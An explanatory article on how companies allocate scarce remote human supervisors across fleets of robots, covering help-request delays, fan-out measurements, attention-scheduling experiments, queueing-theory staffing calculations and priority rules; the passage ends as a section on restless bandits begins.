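# Allocating remote human supervisors across fleets of uncertain robots

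## How a robot fleet shares remote supervisors

A robot fleet is a group of robots that work separately from one another, usually under the same learned control program. Examples include warehouse robots, delivery carts, driverless taxis and the first household humanoids. The companies that run these fleets employ remote supervisors, people who see through a robot's cameras over a network and help it when it is stuck, unsure or at risk. Companies also call them operators, agents or teleoperators. Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox already had such staff when *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal account of a fleet that both shares its supervisors and learns from them.

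Robots in a fleet, unlike those in a swarm, do not cooperate. One robot's trouble affects another's work only by occupying a supervisor the other needs. People cannot follow many robots at once, and they tire, as Ryan Hoque explains in Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023). The robots therefore have to signal when they need attention, and somebody has to decide which to help first.

A robot's control program, called its policy, turns sensor data such as camera images and joint positions into movements. A learned policy works best in situations that resemble its training examples, but robots keep encountering situations that don't. Two estimates help a robot detect this. Uncertainty is an estimate of how far the present situation lies outside what the policy has learned. One way to get it is to train several versions of the policy on different parts of the data and measure how much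 their outputs disagree. Risk is the estimated probability that the robot will soon enter a fault state, such as lying on its side, that it cannot leave without human intervention.

A robot's uncertainty does not always match its risk. In an experiment with four robot arms pushing blocks, Hoque and colleagues saw that a human often had several equally good pushes to choose from and picked one arbitrarily. A policy that learns from such choices will show high uncertainty where any of the pushes would work and nobody needs to step in. A robot can also have low uncertainty and still be at risk, for example when carrying a full tray down a familiar staircase.

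### One help request from start to finish

If a case snags as a warehouse robot slides it onto a shelf, several separate delays follow before the robot returns to work. The fullest public descriptions of these delays come from driverless-vehicle companies, because Senator Edward Markey questioned seven of them about their remote staff in February 2026. Interiano (2026) replied for the truck developer Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and Motional, Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and others sent their own letters.

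The robot must first detect that something is wrong. *ROSA* (2026), a paper on computing for robot factories, says Amazon's warehouse operators step in when a robot fails to complete an action, encounters uncertainty, or reaches a safety-critical state. The time from the start of the trouble to the robot's signal is the detection delay. Designers can shorten it by making the robot quicker to ask for help, but it will then send more requests. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) notes that too many requests frustrate supervisors and cause alert fatigue, while too few leave robots unable to recover.

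The robot then sends a help request to get a supervisor's attention, usually with some context. A Motional car stops, describes the situation and sends a plan for the supervisor to approve or replace, according to Motional's letter. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way network delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports average delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures, with a worst case of 500.

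The robot then waits for a supervisor to start on its request. This wait is the queueing delay, and it is the delay that depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing. At Tesla, remote staff watch a queue of requests, and software assigns each staff member to a vehicle. Waymo's software matches a car with a free agent who is certified for that type of request. Idle supervisors are therefore not always eligible to help, and far fewer staff may be available for a difficult request than are on duty. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are in real time and, when necessary, makes robotaxis unavailable, calls in more people or moves sessions to another centre.

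A supervisor who picks up the request doesn't know what has happened, and the time needed to find out is called the orientation delay. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the tools for this: live views from the exterior cameras, a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, and a rewind function. Even with good tools, a supervisor can miss something. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an experienced operator tightened a bolt by remote control in 20 trials and failed once, when the arm ran into itself. The screen showed the arm's whole posture, but the operator was busy with the bolt and had not noticed it.

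The supervisor then acts, which takes some handling time, and hands control back. The handback can also take time, because a person or system must check that the robot can continue. The bolting system moves to a safe state before control passes in either direction, and it doesn't start a new step until the operator has approved the previous one. At Waymo, the agent returns to a common pool to await the next car.

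Waymo told Markey that cars receive advice, on average, within "a matter of seconds" of requesting it, and that the car settles most of its questions before an agent answers. This average covers mostly easy requests and excludes any delay before the car asks for help. Waymo did not publish the longest waits, which matter most when a fleet is short of supervisors.

### Teleoperation, remote advice and hard reset

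What the supervisor does once connected can differ a great deal, and so can the time it takes.

In teleoperation, the supervisor directly controls the robot's movements. The *Teleoperations* page of Symbotic, which makes warehouse robots, describes how an operator handles a snagged case. The operator replays the robot's failed attempt on video, then guides the robot along ten axes of motion until the case is on the shelf or back in the robot's payload bay. Owners of NEO, a humanoid home robot, can schedule a human expert to guide it through a chore it cannot yet do on its own, according to the manufacturer 1X's *NEO Home Robot* page. The expert wears a virtual-reality headset, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Such a session occupies one person for as long as the chore lasts.

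In remote advice, the supervisor answers a question or approves a plan while the robot keeps control. The supervisor may only need to tell a lost warehouse robot where it is on the map, or tell a stopped robot that the obstacle it detected is a false alarm from its vision software. InOrbit, which sells software for managing robot fleets, lists both among the cases its customers' operators handle, and says a remote takeover usually lasts a few seconds. Waymo's standard example is a car that requests advice on which lane an odd row of traffic cones is meant to close.

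A hard reset is human work that returns a robot to service after a fault it cannot recover from by itself. It often requires someone on site, for example to pick up a robot that has fallen on a kitchen floor. When a Symbotic warehouse robot cannot recover and remote guidance does not help, staff shut down a small section of the warehouse structure and walk in. This stops other robots too, so the company has a clear incentive to resolve faults remotely. Symbotic, the vendor, says remote guidance can handle nearly 90 percent of recoveries, but it does not explain how it counted them.

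Driverless-car companies distinguish advising a vehicle from controlling it, since a vehicle that keeps control can refuse bad advice and does not depend on a fast connection. Among the companies that answered Senator Markey, only Tesla lets its staff drive a car directly, as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles per hour. Koopman disputes the distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that Waymo's advisers are drivers "in a very real sense" even though they are not full teleoperators. His view is supported by an incident in which a Waymo car stayed in control but followed wrong advice. Federal investigators found that the car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey recounts.

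### Ten robots and one supervisor

The allocation problem is to decide which supervisor helps which robot at each moment. Hoque and colleagues state it for *N* robots and *M* supervisors, with *M* much smaller than *N*. The assignments at any moment form a table with a row for each robot and a column for each supervisor. A cell holds a 1 if that supervisor is helping that robot and a 0 otherwise. Each row and each column can contain at most one 1, because a supervisor can help only one robot at a time and a robot needs only one supervisor. The rule that fills in the table at each moment is the allocation policy. It may use anything the company can measure about the robots, including their uncertainty and risk.

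The table can hold at most *M* ones. If more than *M* robots need help, some must wait under any rule for filling in the table.

For example, one supervisor might oversee ten household robots when two of them request help in the same second. One is holding a glass over a tiled floor with low confidence in its grip, and the other is stuck at a door. The glass will take the supervisor 40 seconds and the door 20, so the glass waits 20 seconds if the door goes first, and the door waits 40 if the glass does. A company that wants the least total waiting should send the supervisor to the door first, although most people would choose the glass.

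Even a supervisor who is idle most of the day can have several robots needing help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much human help a single robot arm needed on four tasks, then calculated the load on one operator shared by ten such arms, meaning the share of the operator's time spent helping. The load ranged from 8.5 to 30.8 percent. By a rough calculation at the upper figure, if the arms got into trouble independently, two or more would need the operator at once for nearly 4 percent of the time, or about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because robots with the same policy tend to have trouble with the same things, so a single cause can trigger many requests at once.

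Real fleets have far more than ten robots per supervisor. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent if every car were on the road. This staffing ratio doesn't measure fan-out, the number of robots one person can run effectively. The formal model also overstates supervisors' abilities. Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors understand every scene perfectly and switch between robots instantly, with no orientation delay.

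### Keeping robots busy and keeping people safe

The glass and the door examples illustrate two aims that are easy to confuse. Productivity means keeping as many robots working as possible for the human time spent, while safety means keeping people and the things around them from harm. The aims often align, since a crashed robot does no work. They conflict when a harmless stoppage and a dangerous situation both need a supervisor's attention.

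Hoque and colleagues note that an allocation policy could aim to minimise faults where safety is critical, but they aim instead to maximise return on human effort, roughly the fleet's performance per unit of human time. After an initial training period, the rule that did best in their simulations serves robots already in a fault state first, then uncertain robots, then robots at risk of a fault. It would send the supervisor to a robot that is stuck at a door and needs human help before one that might break a glass in a kitchen. This order is sensible in simulation, where a stopped robot does no work and a fault requires only a short, fixed reset. In a kitchen, a fault can leave broken glass on the floor, possibly with a child nearby. A good score for return on human effort is therefore weak evidence that a rule is safe to use around people.

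How much the conflict matters depends on whether the robots have a safe waiting state, a condition they can hold without danger until help arrives. If the robot with the glass can set it down on the counter, then, like the robot at the door, it needs help only to resume work, and each minute of delay means a minute of lost work. If it can't set the glass down, it needs help to stay safe, and its request has a deadline. A short average waiting time doesn't guarantee that help will arrive before that deadline.

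Robots can wait for help more easily in warehouses than on roads. Symbotic's robots work inside a structure that people enter only after a shutdown, so a stalled robot can usually stay where it is. *Reverse to Advance* proposes pausing only the arm that needs help while the others keep working. On the road, Aurora's design requires a truck to stay safe even if no specialist answers its request, and the truck would pull off the freeway by itself. Other companies describe a similar fallback, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition.

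These design statements don't establish that a robot can always reach its safe waiting state. Markey's office raises this doubt about vehicles that need guidance to get off the road. The same doubt applies indoors. Setting down a glass requires movement, and unless engineers have built a separate routine for it, the robot must rely on the policy that has just signaled that it can't handle the situation.

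A stopped car and its occupants may be in no danger, but the car can still endanger other people by blocking the way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a confused Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer, rather than a remote agent, eventually got in and drove the car out of the way.

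## Measuring how many robots one person can run, from 2003

If each supervisor looks after fewer robots, two of those robots will need help at once less often, but the company has to pay more staff. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed a way to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can run, from only two quantities.

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably while nobody attends to it. It ends when the robot's performance drops below a minimum that the company chooses. Interaction time is how long one helping session takes, including the time the supervisor spends thinking. Fan-out follows from the two:

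fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose a warehouse robot works for nine minutes before it needs help, and each help session takes one minute. Fan-out is then (9 + 1) ÷ 1, or ten robots. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other nine keep working, and by the time the supervisor has helped all ten, the first needs help again. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes would raise fan-out to 19. Halving the session to 30 seconds would have the same effect, so a better screen for the supervisor can raise fan-out as much as a better robot can.

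The two times are related, however. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run alone for much longer, but writing the orders could take so long that the supervisor has less free time than before.

The formula gives very large numbers for some recent robots. On the most demanding of the four tasks in *Reverse to Advance*, the robot arm needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, which implies a fan-out of a little over 30. On the least demanding task it needed 21 seconds in 2,472, which implies almost 120. Staffing a site on these figures would be a mistake, because the formula has no term for waiting. The figures hold only if the supervisor works every second of the shift and each robot needs help exactly when the previous session ends.

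### Races with simulated robots

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea by holding races. Eight people at a time sat at identical computers, each with 18 simulated robots, and searched mazes for ten hidden targets. The fastest won money, because paid volunteers in earlier trials had often not tried very hard. Olsen and Wood estimated fan-out as the average number of robots a person kept moving.

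The study used three types of robot. The simplest stopped at the first obstacle, the second bounced off obstacles and carried on if it could still get closer to its goal, and the third could detect nearby obstacles and plan a way around them.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles and a low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
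| Bounces | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

With 18 robots available, people kept between one and nine running, depending on the robot, the maze and the screen. Fan-out measured in one warehouse is therefore a poor guide to fan-out in a warehouse with different shelving, and a worse guide to fan-out in a home.

Olsen and Wood also had to replace neglect time in their formula. They had first measured it by leaving a robot alone in a maze until it got stuck, which gave numbers that were too high. In the races, people stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, and they gave short, cautious orders to robots they didn't trust. A company that times its robots in an empty test hall risks the same overestimate. The replacement, activity time, runs from a person's command until the robot stops making progress or gets its next command. Fan-out became activity time divided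 by interaction time.

Interaction time depended on the number of robots. In another race, Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots. With slow robots, people kept 4.44 moving on average, and the calculated interaction time was 3.51. When the robots were five times as fast, people kept only 1.62 moving, and interaction time fell to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attributed the difference to monitoring and switching, since a person with more active robots has more to check before each session. If that is right, every robot added to a supervisor's group lengthens the sessions with all the others. The evidence is indirect, though, because they calculated interaction time from fan-out instead of measuring it.

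The speed test also gives a reason not to treat fan-out as a goal, since a company could raise it by slowing its robots down while getting less work done. Multiplying the number of moving robots by their speed gives a rough measure of the ground they covered. By that measure, the fastest robots covered about 80 percent more ground than the slowest, although little more than a third as many were moving at a time.

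### Waiting for a person to be free, to notice and to understand

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put waiting into the formula. A robot may have to wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, which is the queueing delay. It may have to wait because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help. And once it has the supervisor's attention, it still has to wait while that person works out what is wrong and what to do. Cummings and Mitchell count this last wait as part of interaction time and add the other two to it:

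fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

When the wait is zero, this gives the same answer as the original formula. In the warehouse example, an average wait of one minute cuts fan-out from 10 to 5.5, and a two-minute wait cuts it to 4.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, to supervise four simulated military drones. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Each person used one of four displays, with three people per display. The displays ranged from a plain table to software that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

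On average, drones waited 35 seconds for a busy operator, 81.5 seconds while the operator dealt with their problem, and 263.7 seconds for an operator who had not noticed that they needed attention. Including these waits reduced calculated fan-out by 36 percent with the most automated display and by up to 67 percent with the others.

One display highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that needed help at that moment. A fleet dashboard full of forecasts could distract supervisors in the same way.

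Three people per display is a very small sample, and the figure for waits caused by unnoticed trouble is probably too high. Cummings and Mitchell relied on mouse clicks, recording such a wait whenever a drone needed attention and the operator wasn't clicking. An operator who was studying the map and thinking would have counted as not having noticed. Robots that send help requests should shorten this wait, but only for trouble they can detect themselves.

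A harder problem in choosing staff numbers is that waiting time depends on how many robots share the supervisor. Cummings and Mitchell measured it with four drones, and it would have been longer with eight. A company would need to know the wait for a given fleet size before it could use the formula to choose that size, which is one reason to use mathematical models of queues. Cummings and Mitchell offer their formula only as an upper limit.

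### Switching cost, missed alerts and fatigue

Switching cost is the time and effort a supervisor needs to turn from one robot's problem and understand another's. For example, a supervisor looking through a robot's front camera has to remember or find out again what is beside and behind the robot. Switching between different kinds of robots takes more effort, because the supervisor also has to recall what each one can do. Olsen and Goodrich thought that switching cost was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

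There is little direct evidence of how much time operators lose when they switch between robots. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from the cursor when an operator began to work on a drone, but not when the operator had understood its situation. Designers of fleet software still try to prevent needless switching. Hoque and colleagues require each supervisor to stay with a robot for a minimum time, so that small changes in the ranking do not send people back and forth, even though their simulated supervisors lose no time when they switch.

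Supervisors can miss alerts when they have too much or too little to do. Cummings and Mitchell explain that tasks compete for a person's attention under a heavy workload, and that the person becomes bored or complacent under a light one. They cite several studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the warehouse example, each robot takes a tenth of the supervisor's time, so that threshold would allow seven robots instead of ten, even before any allowance for waiting.

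Fatigue is harder to judge from these experiments because they were short. The drone sessions lasted half an hour, and nobody in Olsen and Wood's tests worked for more than two hours. The fan-outs were measured on people who were fresh and, in the races, competing for money. Fan-out is likely to be lower in the seventh hour of a night shift, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

### Letting the system choose the next robot

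Because people overlook robots that need them, it seems sensible to let software decide which robot a supervisor sees next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that attending to an urgent task too late can be catastrophic, and look for ways to compute where an operator's attention should go.

The benefit depends on what the software uses to rank the robots. Olsen and Goodrich compare it to a security system that shows a guard whichever camera has picked up the most movement. On a windy night, the guard will mostly see moving trees. Similarly, software that ranks robots by lack of progress will keep sending the supervisor to one with a broken wheel, when it might be best to give up on that robot.

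*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) describes two experiments on whether people do better when the system sets the order. Participants with no experience with robots searched a simulated office building for disaster victims in 15-minute sessions. They also had to rescue robots that got into trouble.

In the first experiment, 30 people each ran six robots. Every failure was equally hard to fix, so the order in which people fixed them should not have mattered. When people could see all the alerts, failed robots waited a total of 933 seconds before somebody selected them, compared with 1,210 seconds with no alerts. When the system showed one alert at a time, in order of arrival, the total was 1,120 seconds, which was not reliably better than having no alerts. People found about the same number of victims under all three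 arrangements.

In the second experiment, 30 people each supervised eight robots, and some failures took longer to fix than others. One display showed all the alerts, another showed them one at a time in order of arrival, and a third showed only the failure with the shortest expected repair. In theory, doing the shortest job first gets the most repairs done in a given time.

| What the person saw | Failures fixed | Victims missed |
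|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 17.8 | 15 |
| Shortest repair first | 17 | 13 |
| Order of arrival | 15.7 | 11 |

Shortest-first order didn't lead to the extra repairs expected from theory. But the people who saw every alert missed the most victims and reported more frustration, perhaps because choosing among the alerts distracted them from the search.

*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) reported the second experiment first and concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. Two years later, considering both experiments, Lewis and colleagues found that the results did not confirm that software can direct people's attention without making them less efficient. The later conclusion seems fairer, although shortest-first order was a reasonable compromise, since it did not come last on either repairs or missed victims.

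It is still unclear why people did worse when the system chose the next robot for them. One suggestion was that the system sent them to robots far apart in the building, so they had to learn a new scene each time. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues found that the distances between successive robots didn't explain the difference. People may switch more easily when they choose the next task themselves. A cautious company could recommend a robot while leaving the other requests visible. The results might differ for supervisors who only answer requests and don't also look for victims.

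Software can also choose which person helps a robot. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs with one nursing robot. One person in each pair used a remote screen, and the other was beside the robot with an augmented-reality headset. Tasks took less time when software assigned each failure to one of them. The study used only one robot, so nobody had to switch between scenes.

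Supervisors can either share the whole fleet or each run their own robots. Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009), in *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, gave pairs of people 24 simulated robots. Pairs who took 12 robots each searched a somewhat larger area than pairs who shared all 24, but did not find more victims. The team's earlier experiments had found people at or over their limits with 12 robots, so neither arrangement left much spare attention.

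### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work supports the older finding that people struggle with several robots at once, but it has not produced a new maximum. The closest test is *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), in which 23 people guided simulated driverless cars through road works. Between one and four cars requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. Participants could handle several requests, but their performance got worse. The software allowed up to seven simultaneous requests, but Colley and colleagues stopped at four because four were already very demanding in pilot tests.

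The number of requests people resolved also depended on how they helped, and it was lowest when they had to draw the car's path. At the default zoom, a participant had to draw at least ten stretches of path to get one car through, but choosing among routes the system suggested took only three inputs. The result fits the original formula, in which shorter sessions allow more robots. The simulation had no network delay, so real supervisors would probably find the task harder.

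Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, had two people supervise twelve real robots that were learning new tasks. One person stayed at a remote-control station and took over robots when necessary. The other walked among the robots, watched for trouble, called for takeovers and reset the scenes. With the work divided this way, neither person had to keep switching between kinds of task. After training, the robots succeeded in 80 to 95 percent of attempts on four tasks. This is good evidence that two people can keep a dozen robots learning in a laboratory, but success rates don't measure how long the robots waited for help. The result also can't be read as six robots per remote supervisor, because one of the two people was in the room with the robots.

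How many humanoids one person can run remains an open question. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports that supervising more robots increases workload and can reduce a person's awareness of what is happening, while more automation may encourage complacency. It is also unclear, according to the survey, how to make sure that help reaches networked humanoids in time.

None of this rules out the much higher staffing ratios that companies report today. The four cars in Colley and colleagues' hardest test all needed help at once, whereas most cars in a working fleet need none at a given moment. If each of 40 robots needs one minute of help every two hours, one supervisor will be busy a third of the time, although a shared cause could still make several robots need help at once.

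## Queues and priority rules for shared supervisors

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can turn a staffing ratio into a waiting time. It treats each supervisor as a server, like a clerk at a bank counter, and each help request as a customer. The calculation starts with the load on the supervisors. For one supervisor, *Reverse to Advance* gives this formula:

load = number of robots × intervention time ÷ autonomous running time

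For ten arms on the most demanding of its four tasks, this gives a load of 10 × 42 seconds ÷ 1,365 seconds, or 30.8 percent. The operator in these runs only had to restore the scene when an automatic reset failed, so a working fleet with more kinds of problems could have a higher load.

*Reverse to Advance* warns that these averages do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It suggests staggering the robots' work so that fewer need help at once, but its experiment had only one robot and did not test this. Two fleets with the same load can also have very different waits. If one fleet needs a single 40-second session where another needs ten 4-second sessions, the first fleet's robots will wait about ten times as long on average.

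### Forty robots and a handful of supervisors

Call centres use the Erlang C formula to decide how many staff they need, and *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes the same approach for the remote staff of driverless cars. Suppose forty warehouse robots each request help every 30 minutes on average, and sessions average two minutes. The fleet makes 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33, requests a minute, which create 1.33 × 2, or 2.67, minutes of work every minute. Two supervisors could not keep up, so the company needs at least three.

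Call the incoming work *A* and the number of supervisors *M*. Erlang C then has three steps:

B = (A^M ÷ M!) × M ÷ (M − A)

chance of waiting = B ÷ (1 + A + A^2 ÷ 2! + … + A^(M−1) ÷ (M−1)! + B)

mean wait = chance of waiting × session length ÷ (M − A)

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. With four supervisors, B is 6.32 and the other terms in the second line add to 10.38. The chance of waiting is 6.32 ÷ 16.70, or 38 percent, and the mean wait is 0.38 × 2 ÷ 1.33 = 0.57 minutes, or 34 seconds.

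| Supervisors | Load | Requests that wait | Mean wait, Erlang C | Mean wait, corrected for a fleet of 40 | Mean wait if all 40 ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 80% | 4.8 min | 1.4 min | 12.4 min |
| 4 | 67% | 38% | 34 s | 18 s | 9 min |
| 5 | 53% | 16% | 8 s | 5 s | 7 min |

Going from four supervisors to three raises the load on each by a third, to 89 percent, and makes the Erlang C wait more than eight times as long. A company that plans by load alone could easily miss the longer wait, since 89 percent still sounds manageable.

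Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most sessions are short and a few are long, that any supervisor can help any robot, and that robots wait in order of arrival until somebody is free. It also assumes an endless supply of robots, whereas in a real fleet a waiting robot can't send another request. The fifth column corrects for this with a version of the model for a fixed number of machines, each of which runs for 30 minutes on average between sessions. The correction is large with three supervisors, but the queue is shorter only because about four of the forty robots would be out of service at any moment.

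Some requests also wait much longer than the mean. With four supervisors, Erlang C implies that one request in ten waits more than two minutes and about one in 75 waits more than five. This fleet sends 80 requests an hour, so roughly once an hour a robot would wait more than five minutes. A wait that long may be acceptable for a robot parked in an aisle, but not for one holding something over a person.

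If the four supervisors each looked after ten robots instead of sharing all forty, the mean wait would rise from 34 seconds to 4 minutes, because one supervisor could sit idle while another's robots queued. However, supervisors who share forty robots know each one less well. If this added 30 seconds of orientation to every session, the mean wait with sharing would be about 2.5 minutes, and most of the benefit of sharing would be lost.

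A company may have good commercial reasons to accept some waiting. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled remotely driven trucks. With 0.6 remote drivers per truck there was no delay, and below that ratio the losses rose steeply. The overall gain was still greater with 0.5 drivers per truck, because the savings on wages outweighed the cost of the delays. Choosing staff numbers this way is sensible only if the trucks can wait safely.

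### Requests that arrive together

Suppose a change in the warehouse lighting confuses all forty robots at once. Each of the four supervisors helps one robot at a time, and each robot needs two minutes of help. Clearing the queue takes 20 minutes. The mean wait is 9 minutes, and the last four robots wait 18.

Extra staff help much less in a surge than on an ordinary day. A fifth supervisor cuts the mean wait from 34 seconds to 8 on an ordinary day, but only from nine minutes to seven in the surge. The company would need 20 supervisors to reach every robot within two minutes during the surge, and they would be busy only 13 percent of the time on an ordinary day. Few companies will pay for that, so protection against a surge has to come mainly from robots that can wait safely.

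*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* makes a similar comparison for the whole United States, using Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote drivers would be needed if every vehicle drove itself. If all the vehicles concerned needed a remote driver at once, there would be 147,000 requests, or nearly eight per driver.

Smaller groups of requests can also arrive together. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) worked out how to staff a centre that receives its work in batches. Most of their batches come from a single vehicle. In a scheme called look-ahead assistance, a driverless car approaching something it can't interpret sends its current state to the centre. Software simulates many ways the next moments could unfold, and people decide what the car should do in each. One car therefore occupies many people at once. The mathematics would be much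 the same if each task in the batch came from a different robot.

Daw and colleagues calculate the smallest staff that keeps the chance of finding every supervisor busy to at most one in a thousand. They also calculate the staff needed under a stricter standard, which requires every task in a new batch to start immediately. They find that the required staff grows in proportion to the size of the batches but more slowly than the number of batches. People in the Los Angeles area drive about twice as many miles a year as people in the Minneapolis area, so driverless cars there would send about twice as many batches. With 100 tasks per batch, Los Angeles would need 2,150 supervisors, only 84 percent more than the 1,170 needed in Minneapolis.

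A planner who counts the tasks per hour but overlooks batches will hire too few people. In the warehouse example, suppose the 80 hourly requests came in eight batches of ten. With unlimited supervisors, an average of 2.7 would be busy, as before, but the number busy would vary more, with its standard deviation rising from 1.6 to 3.8. A team would need at least ten supervisors to start on a whole batch at once.

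Large fleets normally need fewer supervisors per robot because their requests for help average out. This advantage can disappear when many robots need help at once for the same reason. If each software fault or network failure affects a tenth of the fleet, doubling the fleet also doubles the number of requests that arrive together. The company would then need about twice the staff to keep the same chance of an immediate answer.

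Staffing estimates for driverless cars also depend heavily on how often the cars need help. Daw and colleagues assumed that each task takes one minute and, for their city figures, used Waymo's reported rate of one disengagement (an event in which the car stops driving itself) per 11,154 miles. In *Beyond safety drivers* (2020), Hampshire, Bao and colleagues calculated that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers if a tenth of vehicles were driverless. They also proposed a national monitoring system modeled on air traffic control.

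Waymo's ratio of roughly 43 cars per agent in February 2026 is far below that figure. Part of the difference is that taxis drive more than private cars, but the mileages Daw and colleagues use, 70,000 a year for a New York taxi and about 13,500 for an average American driver, explain only a factor of five. Much of the rest is probably because a Waymo car can request advice while it continues to drive itself, and a count of disengagements would miss most of these requests.

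### Three ways to order the queue

When every session takes equally long, no priority rule can shorten the average wait. In the surge of forty robots, the average is nine minutes regardless of which robots go first. The rule only determines which robots wait longer, but this matters a great deal if one of them is dangerous.

When sessions differ in length, the order in which the supervisor takes them also changes the average wait. Suppose one supervisor has three requests from household robots, listed here in order of arrival. The harm figures are the company's own judgement of how bad each minute of waiting is.

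| Request | Session length | Harm per minute of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with its gripper caught in a towel | 6 min | 1 |
| Robot stuck at a closed door | 1 min | 1 |
| Robot holding a hot pan | 3 min | 9 |

The supervisor could take the requests in order of arrival, take the shortest first, or start with the one where each minute of help prevents the most harm.

| Rule | Order | Mean wait | Total harm while waiting |
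|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Towel, door, pan | 4.3 min | 69 |
| Shortest job first | Door, pan, towel | 1.7 min | 13 |
| Most harm avoided per minute of help | Pan, door, towel | 2.3 min | 7 |

Shortest job first gives the lowest mean wait, but total harm is lowest when requests are served in descending order of harm per minute of waiting divided by session length. The pan needs a three-minute session and adds 9 units of harm for each minute it waits, while the door needs one minute and adds 1 unit. Serving the pan first delays the door by three minutes, which adds 3 units of harm. Serving the door first delays the pan by one minute, which adds 9. The same comparison works for any two neighbours in the queue, so once the whole queue is in this order, swapping neighbours cannot reduce the harm. This method is called Smith's rule, after a 1956 result in scheduling.

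Each rule has practical drawbacks. First come, first served needs no estimates and keeps any one robot from waiting indefinitely, but it doesn't account for danger. Under shortest job first, a steady stream of quick requests could leave a robot with a long problem waiting for hours. People may also fail to achieve the theoretical gain, as they did in Lewis and colleagues' experiment with victims and failed robots. Smith's rule needs estimates of harm and session length, and a supervisor may not know how long a problem will take until looking at it.

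Smith's rule also assumes that harm builds up steadily. A pan that will catch fire in two minutes is an exception, because almost all the harm comes at once. A company could give such requests a latest start time and use Smith's rule only for the others. A supervisor must still be free by that time, which no ordering of the queue can guarantee.

Some robots may solve their own problems while they wait, so it is also harder to decide which one to help first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies software agents that share one person and can keep searching for an answer after asking. Taking the most urgent question first is optimal if only the person can answer, every answer takes equally long, and the agents have no other work. But when agents can find answers themselves, no method of scoring each agent separately gives the best order in every case.

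Wang and colleagues give an example in which adding a third task changes which of the first two a person should answer first. Task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10 percent chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. Task C is even less urgent, and only the person can resolve it. With C added, the person should answer B first, for a cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the meantime and leave the person free for C. A supervisor faces a similar choice when one of several stuck robots is still trying to plan its way around an obstacle.

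Accounting for how tasks delay one another matters more for large groups. Wang and colleagues compared a policy that ignores these delays with one that estimates the delay for each pair of tasks. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the simpler policy's cost averaged 1.2 percent above the optimum, with a worst case of 21 percent. The pairwise policy averaged 0.07 percent above. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 12 percent lower than the simpler one's. Scoring each robot separately is therefore a reasonable shortcut for a small group, but it could raise costs considerably for a fleet. The evidence comes from software agents and one person who always answers correctly, so the percentages may not carry over to robots.

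### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

A supervisor can also help a robot before it gets stuck. An ordinary queue doesn't include this choice, because every customer in it needs a server. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that covers both robots that are stuck and robots that are not.

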